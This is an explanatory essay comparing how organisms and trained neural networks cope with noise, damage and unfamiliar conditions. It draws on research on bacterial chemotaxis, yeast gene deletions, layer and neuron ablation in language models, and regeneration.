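# Evolved robustness in organisms and the brittleness of trained AI

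## Kinds of robustness and how each is measured

A system is robust if it keeps performing a function under a stated kind and size of disturbance. Biologists study robustness in cells, embryos and whole animals, which go on living and reproducing through chemical noise, wounds, mutations and changes of weather. Computer scientists study it in artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, which can do a task very well and then fail at it after a change that looks trivial to a person. People often use this contrast between robust organisms and brittle networks to argue that AI lacks something organisms have, but how much of the contrast holds up depends a good deal on what one measures.

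An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, into another, such as a score for each possible label. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, describe it as a composition of simple functions called layers, each working on the output of earlier ones. Adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, determine what each layer computes. Much robustness research uses classifiers, which are networks that pick the label with the highest score. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each with one label, and regions with different labels meet at the decision boundary.

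### A function, not a state

A tardigrade, an animal about a millimetre long, almost stops its metabolism when it dries out. It can stay that way for years and becomes active again when water returns. Its survival is robust because it stays alive even though its internal state changes drastically. Biologists use a separate word, homeostasis, for keeping a state steady, such as body temperature. *Understanding Regulation of Metabolism through Feasibility Analysis* makes the same distinction between function and state inside a cell. When a disturbance changes the amount of an enzyme, the rate at which material flows through a chosen pathway (the function) can hold steady while the concentrations of the cell's chemicals (the state) change.

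Instability sometimes produces robustness. HIV mutates so fast that an infection is likely to contain variants that a given drug does not stop. Many individual virus particles are defective, but the infection persists. A claim about robustness therefore has to name the system, in this case the infection, as well as the function.

One also has to specify the disturbance. A modern airliner with electronic controls can withstand turbulence and the failure of most single components, but a total loss of electrical power is extremely dangerous. The Wright brothers' Flyer was much less robust in nearly every respect, but a power failure could not affect it because it had no electrical controls.

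Biologists and AI researchers usually mean different things by robustness. Biologists usually count disturbances from both inside and outside the organism. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) observes that in AI the word usually refers to immunity to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Hornischer's example is a model trained on patients from a few hospitals and then used in many. Someone who calls organisms more robust than networks may therefore be comparing a worm's tolerance of deleted genes with a model's tolerance of new hospitals. For a claim about robustness to be true or false, it must specify the system, the function, the disturbance and its size, and how much loss of function still counts as persistence.

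### Five kinds of disturbance

A perturbation is any disturbance to a system's inputs, parts, parameters or surroundings. Most of the perturbations that biologists and AI researchers have compared fall into five kinds.

| Disturbance | In an organism | In a network | Usual measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | Chance variation in protein production or nerve signals | Random changes to the input numbers | Mean performance over many random draws |
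| Loss of parts | Dead cells, a lost limb, a brain lesion | Ablation: researchers switch off or remove units | Performance left as the losses grow |
| Change to genes or parameters | Mutation | Random changes to the weights, or coarser rounding of them | Share of changes that leave performance intact |
| Unfamiliar conditions | A new climate, food or predator | Distribution shift | Drop in performance from old conditions to new |
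| Inputs chosen by an adversary | Camouflage, mimicry, deception | Adversarial examples, inputs that someone alters slightly so that the model errs | Performance under the most harmful input a search can find |

An adversary chooses a change with a particular system in mind, whereas noise arises independently of the system it affects. The two can be the same size and even look alike.

Genes and parameters are the loosest match in the table. Genes influence how a body grows rather than listing the brain's connection strengths. Growth can absorb some genetic changes before the animal is fully formed, a tendency biologists call canalization. A network's parameters are its connection strengths, so changing them affects the finished system immediately. If a mutant animal fares better than a network with altered weights, development may be part of the reason.

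The sizes of different kinds of disturbance are also hard to compare. Researchers measure the size of a change to a network's input with a norm, a rule that assigns a length to a list of numbers. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The attack size, written ε (epsilon), is the largest norm an attacker's change may have. In an image of 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ attack size of 0.03 allows every pixel to shift by 3% of the range, and if every pixel shifts by that much, the ℓ2 norm of the change is 3. A value of ε is therefore meaningless without its norm. Injuries and heat waves can be measured too, in grams of tissue or degrees, but these units can't be converted into changes in pixels. Researchers can make a fair comparison by giving organisms and networks the same disturbance, as when people and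 networks label the same altered pictures, or by scaling each disturbance to what the system ordinarily encounters.

### Average case and worst case

Suppose *D*(*p*) is a system's performance under a disturbance *p*, relative to its undisturbed performance: 1 if nothing changes, 0.8 if a cell's energy output falls by a fifth, 0 if the function fails. Suppose also that *ψ*(*p*) is the probability of each disturbance. The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed a measure of robustness that *Conditional robustness analysis for fragility discovery and target identification in biochemical networks* gives, in slightly different notation, as

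$$R_{\text{average}} = \int \psi(p)\,D(p)\,dp$$

This is expected performance: weight the performance under each disturbance by its probability and add everything up. Worst-case robustness drops the probabilities and keeps only the lowest value among all disturbances up to a given size:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(\varepsilon) = \min_{\lVert p\rVert \le \varepsilon} D(p)$$

Machine learning has the same pair in terms of loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse, so that the lowest performance becomes the highest loss. For a classifier *h*, an input *x* with correct label *y*, and a change *δ* to the input, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set out formulas equivalent to

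$$\text{average loss} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\big]$$

$$\text{worst-case loss} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

where 𝔼 stands for a mean. Even the worst-case formula averages over inputs. It takes the most harmful change for each picture separately, then the mean over pictures. One can also turn the question round and ask how large a change has to be. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines adversarial robustness as the length of the smallest change that flips the label, averaged over inputs, and has a separate measure for random noise.

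The minimum over a set can never exceed the average over the same set, so a good worst case guarantees a good average. But a system with a good average can still have a very bad worst case. For example, if an organism with 5,000 genes is unaffected by the loss of any one of them except a single gene, whose loss is fatal, its average robustness to losing a random gene is 0.9998 and its worst-case robustness is 0.

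Average and worst-case robustness can differ greatly when inputs are made of many numbers, for geometric reasons. Consider a classifier whose decision boundary is flat, and an image of 10,000 pixels at distance *d* from it. A change of length just over *d*, aimed straight at the boundary, flips the label. In a change in a random direction, only about 1/√10,000, or one hundredth, of the length typically points toward or away from the boundary. A random change of length 10*d* therefore moves the image only about 0.1*d* toward or away from the boundary, and the chance that it crosses is below one in a billion billion. For changes of length up to 10*d*, this classifier has nearly perfect average robustness but no worst-case robustness. Real networks have curved boundaries, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe them as also tolerating random noise while being very sensitive to chosen changes.

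The ranking of two systems can flip as well. A system that scores 0.7 under every disturbance has a better worst case than one that scores 0.95 nearly everywhere and 0 in a small corner, and a worse average. Robey and colleagues propose a measure for the ground between. An input counts as a failure only if the share of disturbances that cause an error exceeds a tolerance *ρ*:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\delta}\big[h(x+\delta)\neq y\big] > \rho$$

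A classifier has to withstand 99% of the disturbances around an input when *ρ* = 0.01. When *ρ* = 0, it has to withstand all of them except a set of probability zero, which is almost the same as worst-case robustness.

Experimenters can estimate an average by sampling, with more samples giving a better estimate, but they have to search for a worst case. Any harmful input they find proves that the system can fail, but an unsuccessful search proves little because a better one might succeed. The exact worst case is usually infeasible to compute for deep networks, so researchers report robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under the strongest known attack of a given size. Later attacks can only lower that number.

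Much of the evidence about robustness in organisms is of a different type from the evidence about trained networks. Biologists commonly measure robustness to mutation by making many mutants and counting those that still function, which gives an average. The best-known evidence that networks are brittle comes from deliberately searching for inputs that make them fail, which tests the worst case. The two kinds of result are therefore not directly comparable. Neither an average nor a worst case captures robustness to unfamiliar conditions well, because nobody can list in advance every condition a system might meet, let alone give each a probability.

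### Evolution, development and training

Evolution, development and learning shape an organism on very different timescales. In evolution, parents pass on genes with occasional copying errors and, in sexual species, in new combinations. Variants whose carriers leave more surviving offspring become more common over generations. In development, a fertilized egg divides and grows into a body with a nervous system, while genes, chance and surroundings influence what each cell becomes. Learning then changes the connections between nerve cells throughout the animal's life.

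A network begins with developers, who choose its architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections), collect data and typically set the parameters to random values. Training runs examples through the network and computes the loss. Calculus then gives the gradient, which is, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The training program shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this many times:

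$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta} L(\theta)$$

Here *θ* is the full set of parameters, *η* the step size and *L* the mean loss on the examples. Since *L* is a mean, ordinary training improves average performance and has no term for the worst case. Large language models are first pre-trained on a huge body of text, then trained further on narrower data or with rewards for good answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also includes data curation before these stages and monitoring and updates after release, with considerable overlap between stages.

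After release, a model's parameters mostly stay fixed. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this norm "train-then-fix" and argue against it for systems that keep receiving a measure of their success. The exceptions they cite include Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit, whose cycle of release, data collection and update takes one and a half to two hours. Another is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which has matched drivers to riders with an algorithm that updates itself in use. Such cases may be rare less for technical reasons than because an updated model loses its certification. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies this as the main drawback of letting a released model learn, since every benchmark report, security review and sign-off refers to one exact set of parameter values, which an update changes.

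Language models can adapt in some ways without changing their parameters. They can pick up a new task from examples in the text a user supplies, an ability known as in-context learning. The effects last only as long as that text remains in the model's input.

### Which stage to compare with which

*Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) argues that training a neural network from scratch may be closer to simulating evolution than to human learning, because a network that starts from random parameters has far more to acquire than an adult learning a new concept. People commonly compare training to human learning because both adjust connections, but Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) also stress, in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, that a brain starts life with structure and reflexes produced by generations of selection. If training stands for evolution,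 parameters correspond to genes and the training objective to fitness, a comparison that *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) makes "loosely speaking". In-context learning then corresponds to adaptation within a lifetime, as *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) also proposes. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that pre-training falls somewhere between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning.

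Quintin Pope and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy give reasons to distrust the analogy between evolution and AI training. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope points out that what each generation learns is lost when it dies, so only changes in the genome carry over, apart from human culture. Gradient training has no such bottleneck, because each step starts from the parameters the previous step left. Karpathy doubts the analogy with animals altogether. In remarks quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, he says that developers train models to imitate humans and their data on the internet, which is a different process from evolution. In his essay *The space of minds*, he says the most important difference is the objective, which is survival for animals and solving the problem or winning the user's approval for language models.

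Whether networks are brittle because they have had too little optimization is an argument that the choice of comparison can decide before any evidence is considered. The claim sounds odd if a language model is compared with one person, since the model trains on trillions of word fragments and no person encounters trillions of words in a lifetime. It sounds reasonable if the model is compared with evolution, since training lasts only a few months.

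It also affects what an experiment measures. An animal in a new place keeps learning during the experiment, while a network with fixed parameters can adapt only through its context, if at all. A month-long test therefore measures continued learning as much as the robustness of what evolution or training had already produced. The difference hardly matters when the test is an image shown for a fraction of a second. For sudden damage and single images, then, it is fair to compare a trained network with an adult animal at one moment. For a long stay in new surroundings, the fair comparison is between an animal and a network that developers keep updating. For mutation, there may be no good comparison.

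There are three competing explanations for any gap that remains once the measures and stages match. The optimization explanation is that selection has exposed organisms to far more disturbances, and to different kinds, than training has exposed networks to. The body explanation is that robustness comes from having a body to keep alive and from being able to move, touch and look again, while most networks only receive their inputs. The architecture explanation is that the difference comes from how the parts fit together, for example in feedback loops and in degeneracy, the ability of structurally different parts to do the same job under some conditions.

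## How organisms and trained networks cope with damage

Damage is probably the easiest disturbance to study in the same way in organisms and trained networks, because an experimenter can remove or disable a part of either and measure how well the system still works. In organisms, feedback can correct errors as they arise, and spare or overlapping parts can fill in for missing ones. Development can compensate for a disturbance while the body is still growing, and some animals regrow lost parts. Language models have rough counterparts to some of these mechanisms, although nobody designed the models to survive damage.

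### Feedback control

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new direction. When it senses more of an attractant (typically a nutrient) along its path, it tumbles less often and so travels further toward the source, a behaviour called chemotaxis. If an experimenter adds attractant evenly everywhere, the bacterium tumbles less often at first but then returns to its original rate, whatever the new concentration. *Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* (2023) describes this return, called exact or perfect adaptation, which leaves the bacterium ready to respond to the next change.

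Earlier experiments and models had shown that adaptation stays precise even when the amounts of the cell's proteins and the speeds of their reactions change dramatically. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, explained this with integral feedback, a standard engineering method. An integral controller adds up the error over time and pushes back in proportion to the total. The total keeps changing as long as any error remains, so the system can settle only where the error is zero.

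In *E. coli*, small chemical tags called methyl groups store the running total. They sit on the receptors that detect the attractant. Active receptors promote tumbling, attractant makes receptors less active, and methyl groups make them more active. As *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* explains, an enzyme called CheR adds methyl groups mainly to inactive receptors, and another, CheB, removes them mainly from active ones. Suppose *a* is the share of receptors that are active and *m* is the average number of methyl groups per receptor. A simplified equation for methylation is

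$$\frac{dm}{dt} = k_R(1-a) - k_B\,a$$

where *k*<sub>R</sub> and *k*<sub>B</sub> are the working speeds of CheR and CheB. Methylation stops changing when activity reaches *a*\* = *k*<sub>R</sub>/(*k*<sub>R</sub> + *k*<sub>B</sub>). Rewriting the equation in terms of *a*\* and integrating gives

$$m(t) = m(0) - (k_R+k_B)\int_0^t \big(a(\tau)-a^*\big)\,d\tau$$

So the methylation level records the accumulated error in activity. Activity returns to the same level at every attractant concentration because the concentration does not appear in the formula for *a*\*. For example, if *k*<sub>R</sub> = 1 and *k*<sub>B</sub> = 2, the resting activity is 1/3. If attractant lowers activity to 0.1, methylation rises at a rate of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, then more and more slowly until activity is back at 1/3.

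*Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* gives a more general argument for this result, which doesn't depend on the equation above. As activity rises, CheR works more slowly and CheB works faster, so their rates are equal at only one activity, whatever the rate constants. The constants determine what that activity is. In the example above, a cell with twice as much CheR would have a resting activity of 1/2, so it would tumble more, but it would still adapt exactly. With no CheR, the resting activity would be zero and the cell would hardly tumble. The feedback therefore tolerates large changes in the amounts of its parts but fails if one is missing.

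Real bacteria meet the conditions for exact adaptation only approximately. The rate of methylation must depend only on activity, not on how many methyl groups the receptors already carry. In bacteria with only one type of receptor, however, the experiments in *Tethered particle motion of the adaptation enzyme CheR in bacterial chemotaxis* showed that the rate fell sharply as methylation increased. Another problem is that a bacterium's own swimming changes the concentrations it senses. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) used models and simulations in *Limits of feedback control in bacterial chemotaxis* to study this effect, which can push the system abruptly into a different mode of behaviour in steep gradients. They found that when the effect is strong, no single type of cell performs best in every environment, and suggested that a population might benefit from varied cells.

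Other circuits can also produce adaptation. Sontag (2025), in *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology*, describes incoherent feedforward, in which a signal turns a response on quickly and suppresses it by a slower route. But Yi and colleagues argue that adaptation can survive changes in the system's parts only if it involves some form of integral control.

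### Redundancy, degeneracy and canalization

Feedback helps when a part works too much or too little, but when a part is gone, something else has to do its job. The simplest substitute is a spare copy, such as a second kidney or a duplicate gene, which biologists call redundancy. They call it degeneracy when the substitute's functions only partly overlap with those of the lost part. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, gives the example of two chemical pathways that cells use to break down glucose. The pathways can substitute for each other if necessary, though their overall effects on the cell differ.

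Nervous systems also have degeneracy. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes work by the neuroscientist Eve Marder on the pyloric rhythm, which a small circuit of neurons generates in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Two simulated circuits with completely different ion channels and connection strengths produced the same firing pattern. Recordings from real animals also showed similar rhythms despite structural differences between individuals.

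Overlapping parts can be more useful than exact copies because help can pass along a chain. Suppose one worker can do jobs X and Y and another can do Y and Z. If demand shifts from X to Z, the second worker can move from Y to Z and the first from X to Y, so spare capacity at X helps with Z even though neither worker can do both. In *Networked buffering*, Whitacre and Bender (2010) simulated simple cells whose proteins either overlapped in this way or came in identical groups, with the same total capabilities. The cells with overlapping proteins withstood changes in their surroundings better, and their advantage grew with the size of the system and of the disturbance.

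These simulations assumed that proteins can combine functions almost freely, so they show that degeneracy could make cells robust, but not how much it does in nature. Whitacre lists its total contribution as unknown. However, Whitacre and Bender report a common view that more than half of organisms' robustness to mutation comes from similar distributed effects rather than from duplicate genes.

Canalization works earlier in life, while the body is still forming. In 1891 the embryologist Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a sea urchin embryo after its first division. Each cell could grow into a complete but smaller larva, whereas a fixed plan of construction would have produced two halves. Canalization can also hide genetic differences. Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist reported in 1998 that fruit flies with an impaired form of Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins keep their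 shape, developed many kinds of deformity, such as altered wings and eyes. The kind depended on genetic differences between stocks of flies, which normal development had kept from showing.

### Deleting genes from yeast

The most systematic damage experiment on any organism is probably the yeast deletion project, which ran from 1998 to 2002. Geneticists removed the genes of baker's yeast one at a time and replaced each with a short DNA bar code. This let them grow thousands of mutants in one flask and measure how quickly each bar code became rarer. In *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome*, Giaever, Chu and colleagues reported deletions of 5,916 genes, about 96% of the total, of which 1,105 (18.7%) were essential for growth in a rich medium with glucose. In haploid yeast, which has one copy of each gene, the project produced about 4,800 strains that each survive without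 one particular gene.

So yeast can survive the loss of any one of roughly four-fifths of its genes, but about 15% of the viable strains grew slowly in the rich medium, some at only 12% of the normal rate. *Functional characterization of the S. cerevisiae genome by gene deletion* (1999) describes an earlier stage of the project, in which 40% of the more than 500 strains tested in either rich or minimal medium had growth defects.

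Duplicate genes explain only a small part of this tolerance. Giaever and colleagues found a similar gene elsewhere in the yeast genome for 8.5% of the non-essential genes and 1% of the essential ones. This difference is consistent with duplicates acting as spares, but more than nine in ten non-essential genes had no duplicate. The true share with duplicates is probably somewhat higher, because the project had to leave out some near-identical genes that its method couldn't tell apart.

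Deleting two genes at once reveals some of the backup that single deletions miss. Tong, Evangelista and colleagues crossed yeast lacking one chosen gene with about 4,700 other deletion strains and looked for double mutants that died, even though the cell survives losing either gene alone. The two genes in such a pair often support the same process by different routes. A single deletion can therefore look harmless because the cell has used up a reserve that nobody measured.

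Many other deletions look harmless because the cell doesn't need the gene under ordinary laboratory conditions. Giaever and colleagues found 62 mutants that were unusually sensitive to salt and 128 that were sensitive to alkaline conditions. *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast* reports tests against a much wider range of chemicals and stresses, in which 97% of deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition. In 2014, Patrick Kemmeren and colleagues published measurements of gene activity in 1,484 deletion mutants, and about 53% hardly differed from normal yeast. This is consistent with the deleted genes having been idle, since a cell compensating for a lost gene might be expected to change the activity of other genes. But a backup gene that was already active could compensate without any such change, so these measurements can't separate genes with backups from genes that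 were idle.

Yeast is very robust to losing single genes if robustness means staying alive in favorable lab conditions, but almost every gene is needed for it to grow as well as possible in all the conditions that researchers have tried.

### Deleting layers from language models

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next one. Most are transformers, an architecture whose layers have two main components. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. Each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and passes the sum on, so if a layer is missing, the later layers still receive everything the earlier ones added.

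In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which are small by current standards. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, and models with more layers were more robust. However, deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in Pythia, though not in GPT-2.

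These percentages describe single predictions, and small losses add up over longer text. If a damaged model matched the original on 95% of tokens and its errors were independent, it would match all of the next 20 tokens only about 36% of the time. The effect also depends on which layers are removed. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues skipped blocks of neighbouring layers in Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 36 layers. Skipping a block that spanned the boundary at layer 6 made accuracy collapse, but skipping layers after the 25th made little difference. Running layers 18 to 22 twice slightly improved accuracy on the exam questions they used.

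Lad and colleagues suspect that the residual stream lets training build many partly independent paths through the network, so that losing one leaves the others working. That would be passive robustness, but in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the remaining layers also change what they do. They gave 1,209 factual prompts, such as the start of a sentence about which sport a person plays, to a model with 7 billion parameters. Then they replaced one attention layer's output with its output for an unrelated prompt and measured how much every later layer contributed to the score of the model's preferred answer.

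After the ablation, a later attention layer often raised its contribution. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. If an attention layer added 1 point to the right answer's score, removing it would lower the final score by only about 0.3 points.

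In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested this on ordinary text and with less damage, removing only single attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Later components again compensated, but imperfectly. The amount of repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes they overcompensated, so the model did better without the head.

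They also traced part of the repair, possibly 30%, to a step that has nothing to do with backup. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number *S* that measures the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the divisor falls to a smaller value *S*′ and everything that remains is scaled up. If "direct" stands for the head's own contribution to the score of the correct token, the change in that score is

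$$\Delta\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

If the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ratio *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21, which is less than half the expected loss of 0.5. A routine rescaling can thus look like repair. Calling all of this "self-repair" probably makes language models sound more like living things than they are.

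### A few critical neurons

The experiments on layers remove large pieces, whereas Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for the most damaging small ones in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to a model's input, ranked its neurons by how much their values changed, and then switched neurons off, starting with those that changed most, until performance collapsed. A neuron here is a single number that the network computes, and switching it off means fixing that number at zero.

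Qin and colleagues measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next token, so lower is better. In the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which by their count has more than 1.1 billion neurons, switching off three neurons raised perplexity from about 10 to 22,400. After losing neurons, that model and two others of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on all seven of the study's benchmarks, which covered mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The study's summary attributes a perplexity increase of 20 orders of magnitude to the 72-billion-parameter model, but the detailed results show it in Gemma-7B. Perplexity that high is far worse than random guessing and means the damaged Gemma assigned almost no probability to the correct tokens.

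The collapse was also abrupt. For two smaller models with four critical neurons each, Qin and colleagues tested every combination:

| Critical neurons switched off | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

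This resembles the lethal pairs of yeast genes. Losing any one part does almost no harm because the others compensate, but the system fails when all of them are lost. Someone who tested the four neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

Some models were less fragile. Qin and colleagues counted any tenfold rise in perplexity as a collapse, and the smallest set of neurons they found that could cause one ranged from 3 to 45 across models. In Qwen2.5-32B, disabling 45 neurons raised perplexity from 7.4 to 101, which is severe but far less than the rise in Gemma. Because the search followed a fixed ranking, it may have missed smaller critical sets in some models.

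When Qin and colleagues instead switched off up to 1,000 random neurons in each of three models of about 70 billion parameters, perplexity rose gradually. Two common methods of ranking neurons by importance failed to find the critical ones. Most of the critical neurons were in the outer layers, in the part of the MLP that adds its output to the residual stream. They stayed critical after further training.

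Yeast and language models both tolerate most random losses and fail after a few particular ones. Almost one in five yeast genes is essential by itself, so deleting a random gene kills a yeast cell far more often than losing a random neuron disables a large language model. But a gene is a poor match for a neuron, because deleting a gene removes every copy of a protein from the cell, which is more like removing a whole type of component.

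Brains are a closer comparison. In rats, breathing depends on a group of several hundred brainstem neurons, roughly 3 in every million neurons in the brain, and destroying most of the group badly disrupts breathing. The three critical neurons in the 72-billion-parameter model are about 3 in every billion, a share a thousand times smaller. The same share of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would be about 230, and neuroscientists know of no group that small whose loss would wipe out language.

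Neuroscientists have never been able to search a brain for critical parts as thoroughly as researchers can search a network. As McGrath and colleagues point out, researchers can read every value inside a network and perform as many interventions as they like. They can also undo each intervention, whereas a lesion in an animal is usually permanent. Language models probably depend on a smaller share of their parts than brains do, but some of the apparent difference may arise because networks are easier to search.

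### Highly optimized tolerance

In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed a theory, called highly optimized tolerance, that could explain why a system tolerates so much damage and still has weak points. They argued that when design or evolution makes a system very robust to common disturbances, the system becomes fragile to rare or unforeseen ones.

Their best-known illustration is a forest whose owner wants as many trees as possible but has to leave gaps to stop fires. The best layout puts most of the gaps where sparks usually land. Fires destroy little timber in a normal year, but a spark in an unusual place can burn a huge area.

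The reasoning fits in a short calculation. Suppose disturbance *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the system spends resources *r<sub>i</sub>* on protection against it, and the loss when it happens is 1/*r<sub>i</sub>*. With a fixed budget *R*, the problem is to

$$\text{minimize}\ \sum_i \frac{p_i}{r_i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i r_i = R$$

and the solution is to make each *r<sub>i</sub>* proportional to the square root of *p<sub>i</sub>*. Take two disturbances with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 and a budget of 1. The best plan spends 0.91 on the common one and 0.09 on the rare one, and its average loss is 1.2. Splitting the budget evenly would give an average loss of 2. But if conditions change and the two probabilities trade places, the optimized plan loses 10.9 on average while the even split still loses 2. A disturbance with probability zero receives no protection at all.

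The theory fits organisms fairly well. Protein levels vary constantly from cell to cell, and the feedback in chemotaxis copes with this variation, whereas the complete loss of CheR is rare and disabling. Yeast also carries many genes that matter only under particular stresses. This is consistent with the theory's account of complexity, which Whitacre summarizes as systems adding components to withstand common variations.

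But yeast does not look finely optimized in every respect. Giaever and colleagues checked whether the genes that become more active under a stress are the ones the cell needs to grow well under it. In galactose, fewer than 7% were, and in high salt fewer than 1%. Some of the other genes may back each other up, in which case deleting one gene at a time would not reveal their value. Unless someone measures how often wild yeast meets each stress, the argument also risks being circular, because researchers can label whatever kills yeast "unexpected" after the fact.

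The expected disturbances are much clearer for trained networks, because developers know what happened during training. Ordinary training always runs the network intact, so the probability of missing neurons is zero. The theory therefore predicts no protection against losing neurons, which is consistent with the critical neurons. Some networks are trained with damage through dropout, a method that switches off random units at each step. Lad and colleagues suspect that dropout is one reason GPT-2 withstood their deletions better than Pythia, which would also fit the theory.

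The Hydra effect is harder to reconcile with the theory. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so it had apparently never encountered damage, yet it could partly compensate for it. They call this surprising because the compensation seems to waste parameters. They tentatively suggest that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would make damage an expected disturbance after all. In the other explanations, which involve partly independent paths and the rescaling step, the tolerance is a by-product of transformer architecture.

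Highly optimized tolerance thus explains the fragility of networks better than their tolerance. Surviving random losses but failing after targeted ones is weak evidence for the theory, because any system whose parts differ greatly in importance will show this pattern, whether or not it was optimized. A stronger test would be to train otherwise identical networks with different kinds of damage and see whether each becomes robust to the kind it was trained with and more fragile to the others.

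### Repair and regrowth

All the mechanisms so far work with the parts that remain, but planarians, a group of freshwater flatworms, can replace missing parts. If someone cuts one into several pieces, most pieces can grow into complete worms, including a brain, within a few weeks. After the wound closes, stem cells from the rest of the body multiply and gather beneath it, where they form a bud of new tissue. Chemical signals along the body determine whether the bud becomes a head or a tail. When researchers block one of these signals, a worm that has lost its tail can grow a second head instead. Meanwhile, the old tissue reshapes itself until the worm's proportions are right again.

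Regrowth itself depends on critical parts, such as the stem cells in planarians. If radiation kills these cells, the worm cannot regenerate and dies within weeks. Biologists have rescued such worms by transplanting a single stem cell from a healthy worm.

People cannot regrow a brain, but children in particular can recover from losing a large part of one. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy that drugs don't control. Most of the children walk again, and many speak, even after losing the left hemisphere, which handles most language in most people. They usually have lasting weakness in the hand on the side opposite the operation and lose half of their field of vision. The hemisphere had usually been diseased for a long time, so some functions may have moved to the other side before the operation. In adults, a stroke that destroys far less of the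 left hemisphere often causes lasting problems with language.

This recovery takes months or years of further development and learning, so the closest match is a damaged network that developers continue to train. Engineers commonly retrain a network after removing parts to make it cheaper to run, and the retraining restores much of the lost accuracy. A released model has no process of its own that would start such retraining or rebuild a missing part, but its owners can reload a perfect copy from a file, which is impossible for an animal.

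A few artificial systems do regrow. In *Evolution of Robust Developmental Neural Networks*, Hampton and Adami simulated cells on a grid that all carry the same artificial genome. Each cell's surroundings determine which of its genes are active. The cells divide, release chemicals that spread across the grid, and grow connections to one another. One handwritten genome of ten genes grows into a network that computes NAND, a logical operation that outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Hampton and Adami removed half of the grown tissue, including the seed cell that growth had started from. After 80 time steps, the tissue had grown back in a different shape and computed NAND again. Nobody had programmed or selected for this ability, which came from the growth process itself. They also evolved networks for a harder task, but they demonstrated regrowth only in the network grown from the handwritten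 genome.

Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced the best-known version of neural cellular automata in 2020. Each cell in a grid uses the same small neural network to repeatedly update its state based on its neighbours' states. Training adjusts this network until a single starting cell grows into a target picture, such as a lizard. Some of these automata could repair damage to the picture even though their training had included none, and they became much better at it when the researchers damaged the pictures during training.

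In both systems, as in a planarian, each cell holds the full instructions for growth, so the instructions survive when some cells are destroyed. A language model's parameters compute its output directly, and the model stores no separate instructions for rebuilding them if some are lost.

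## How each copes with unfamiliar conditions

An injured animal or a damaged network usually stays in familiar conditions. In new conditions, even an intact one may behave in ways that used to work but are now wrong. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument that organisms handle new conditions better than trained models. It claims that evolution produces robustness to unforeseen events, whereas machine learning formulates its problems in ways that leave such events out.

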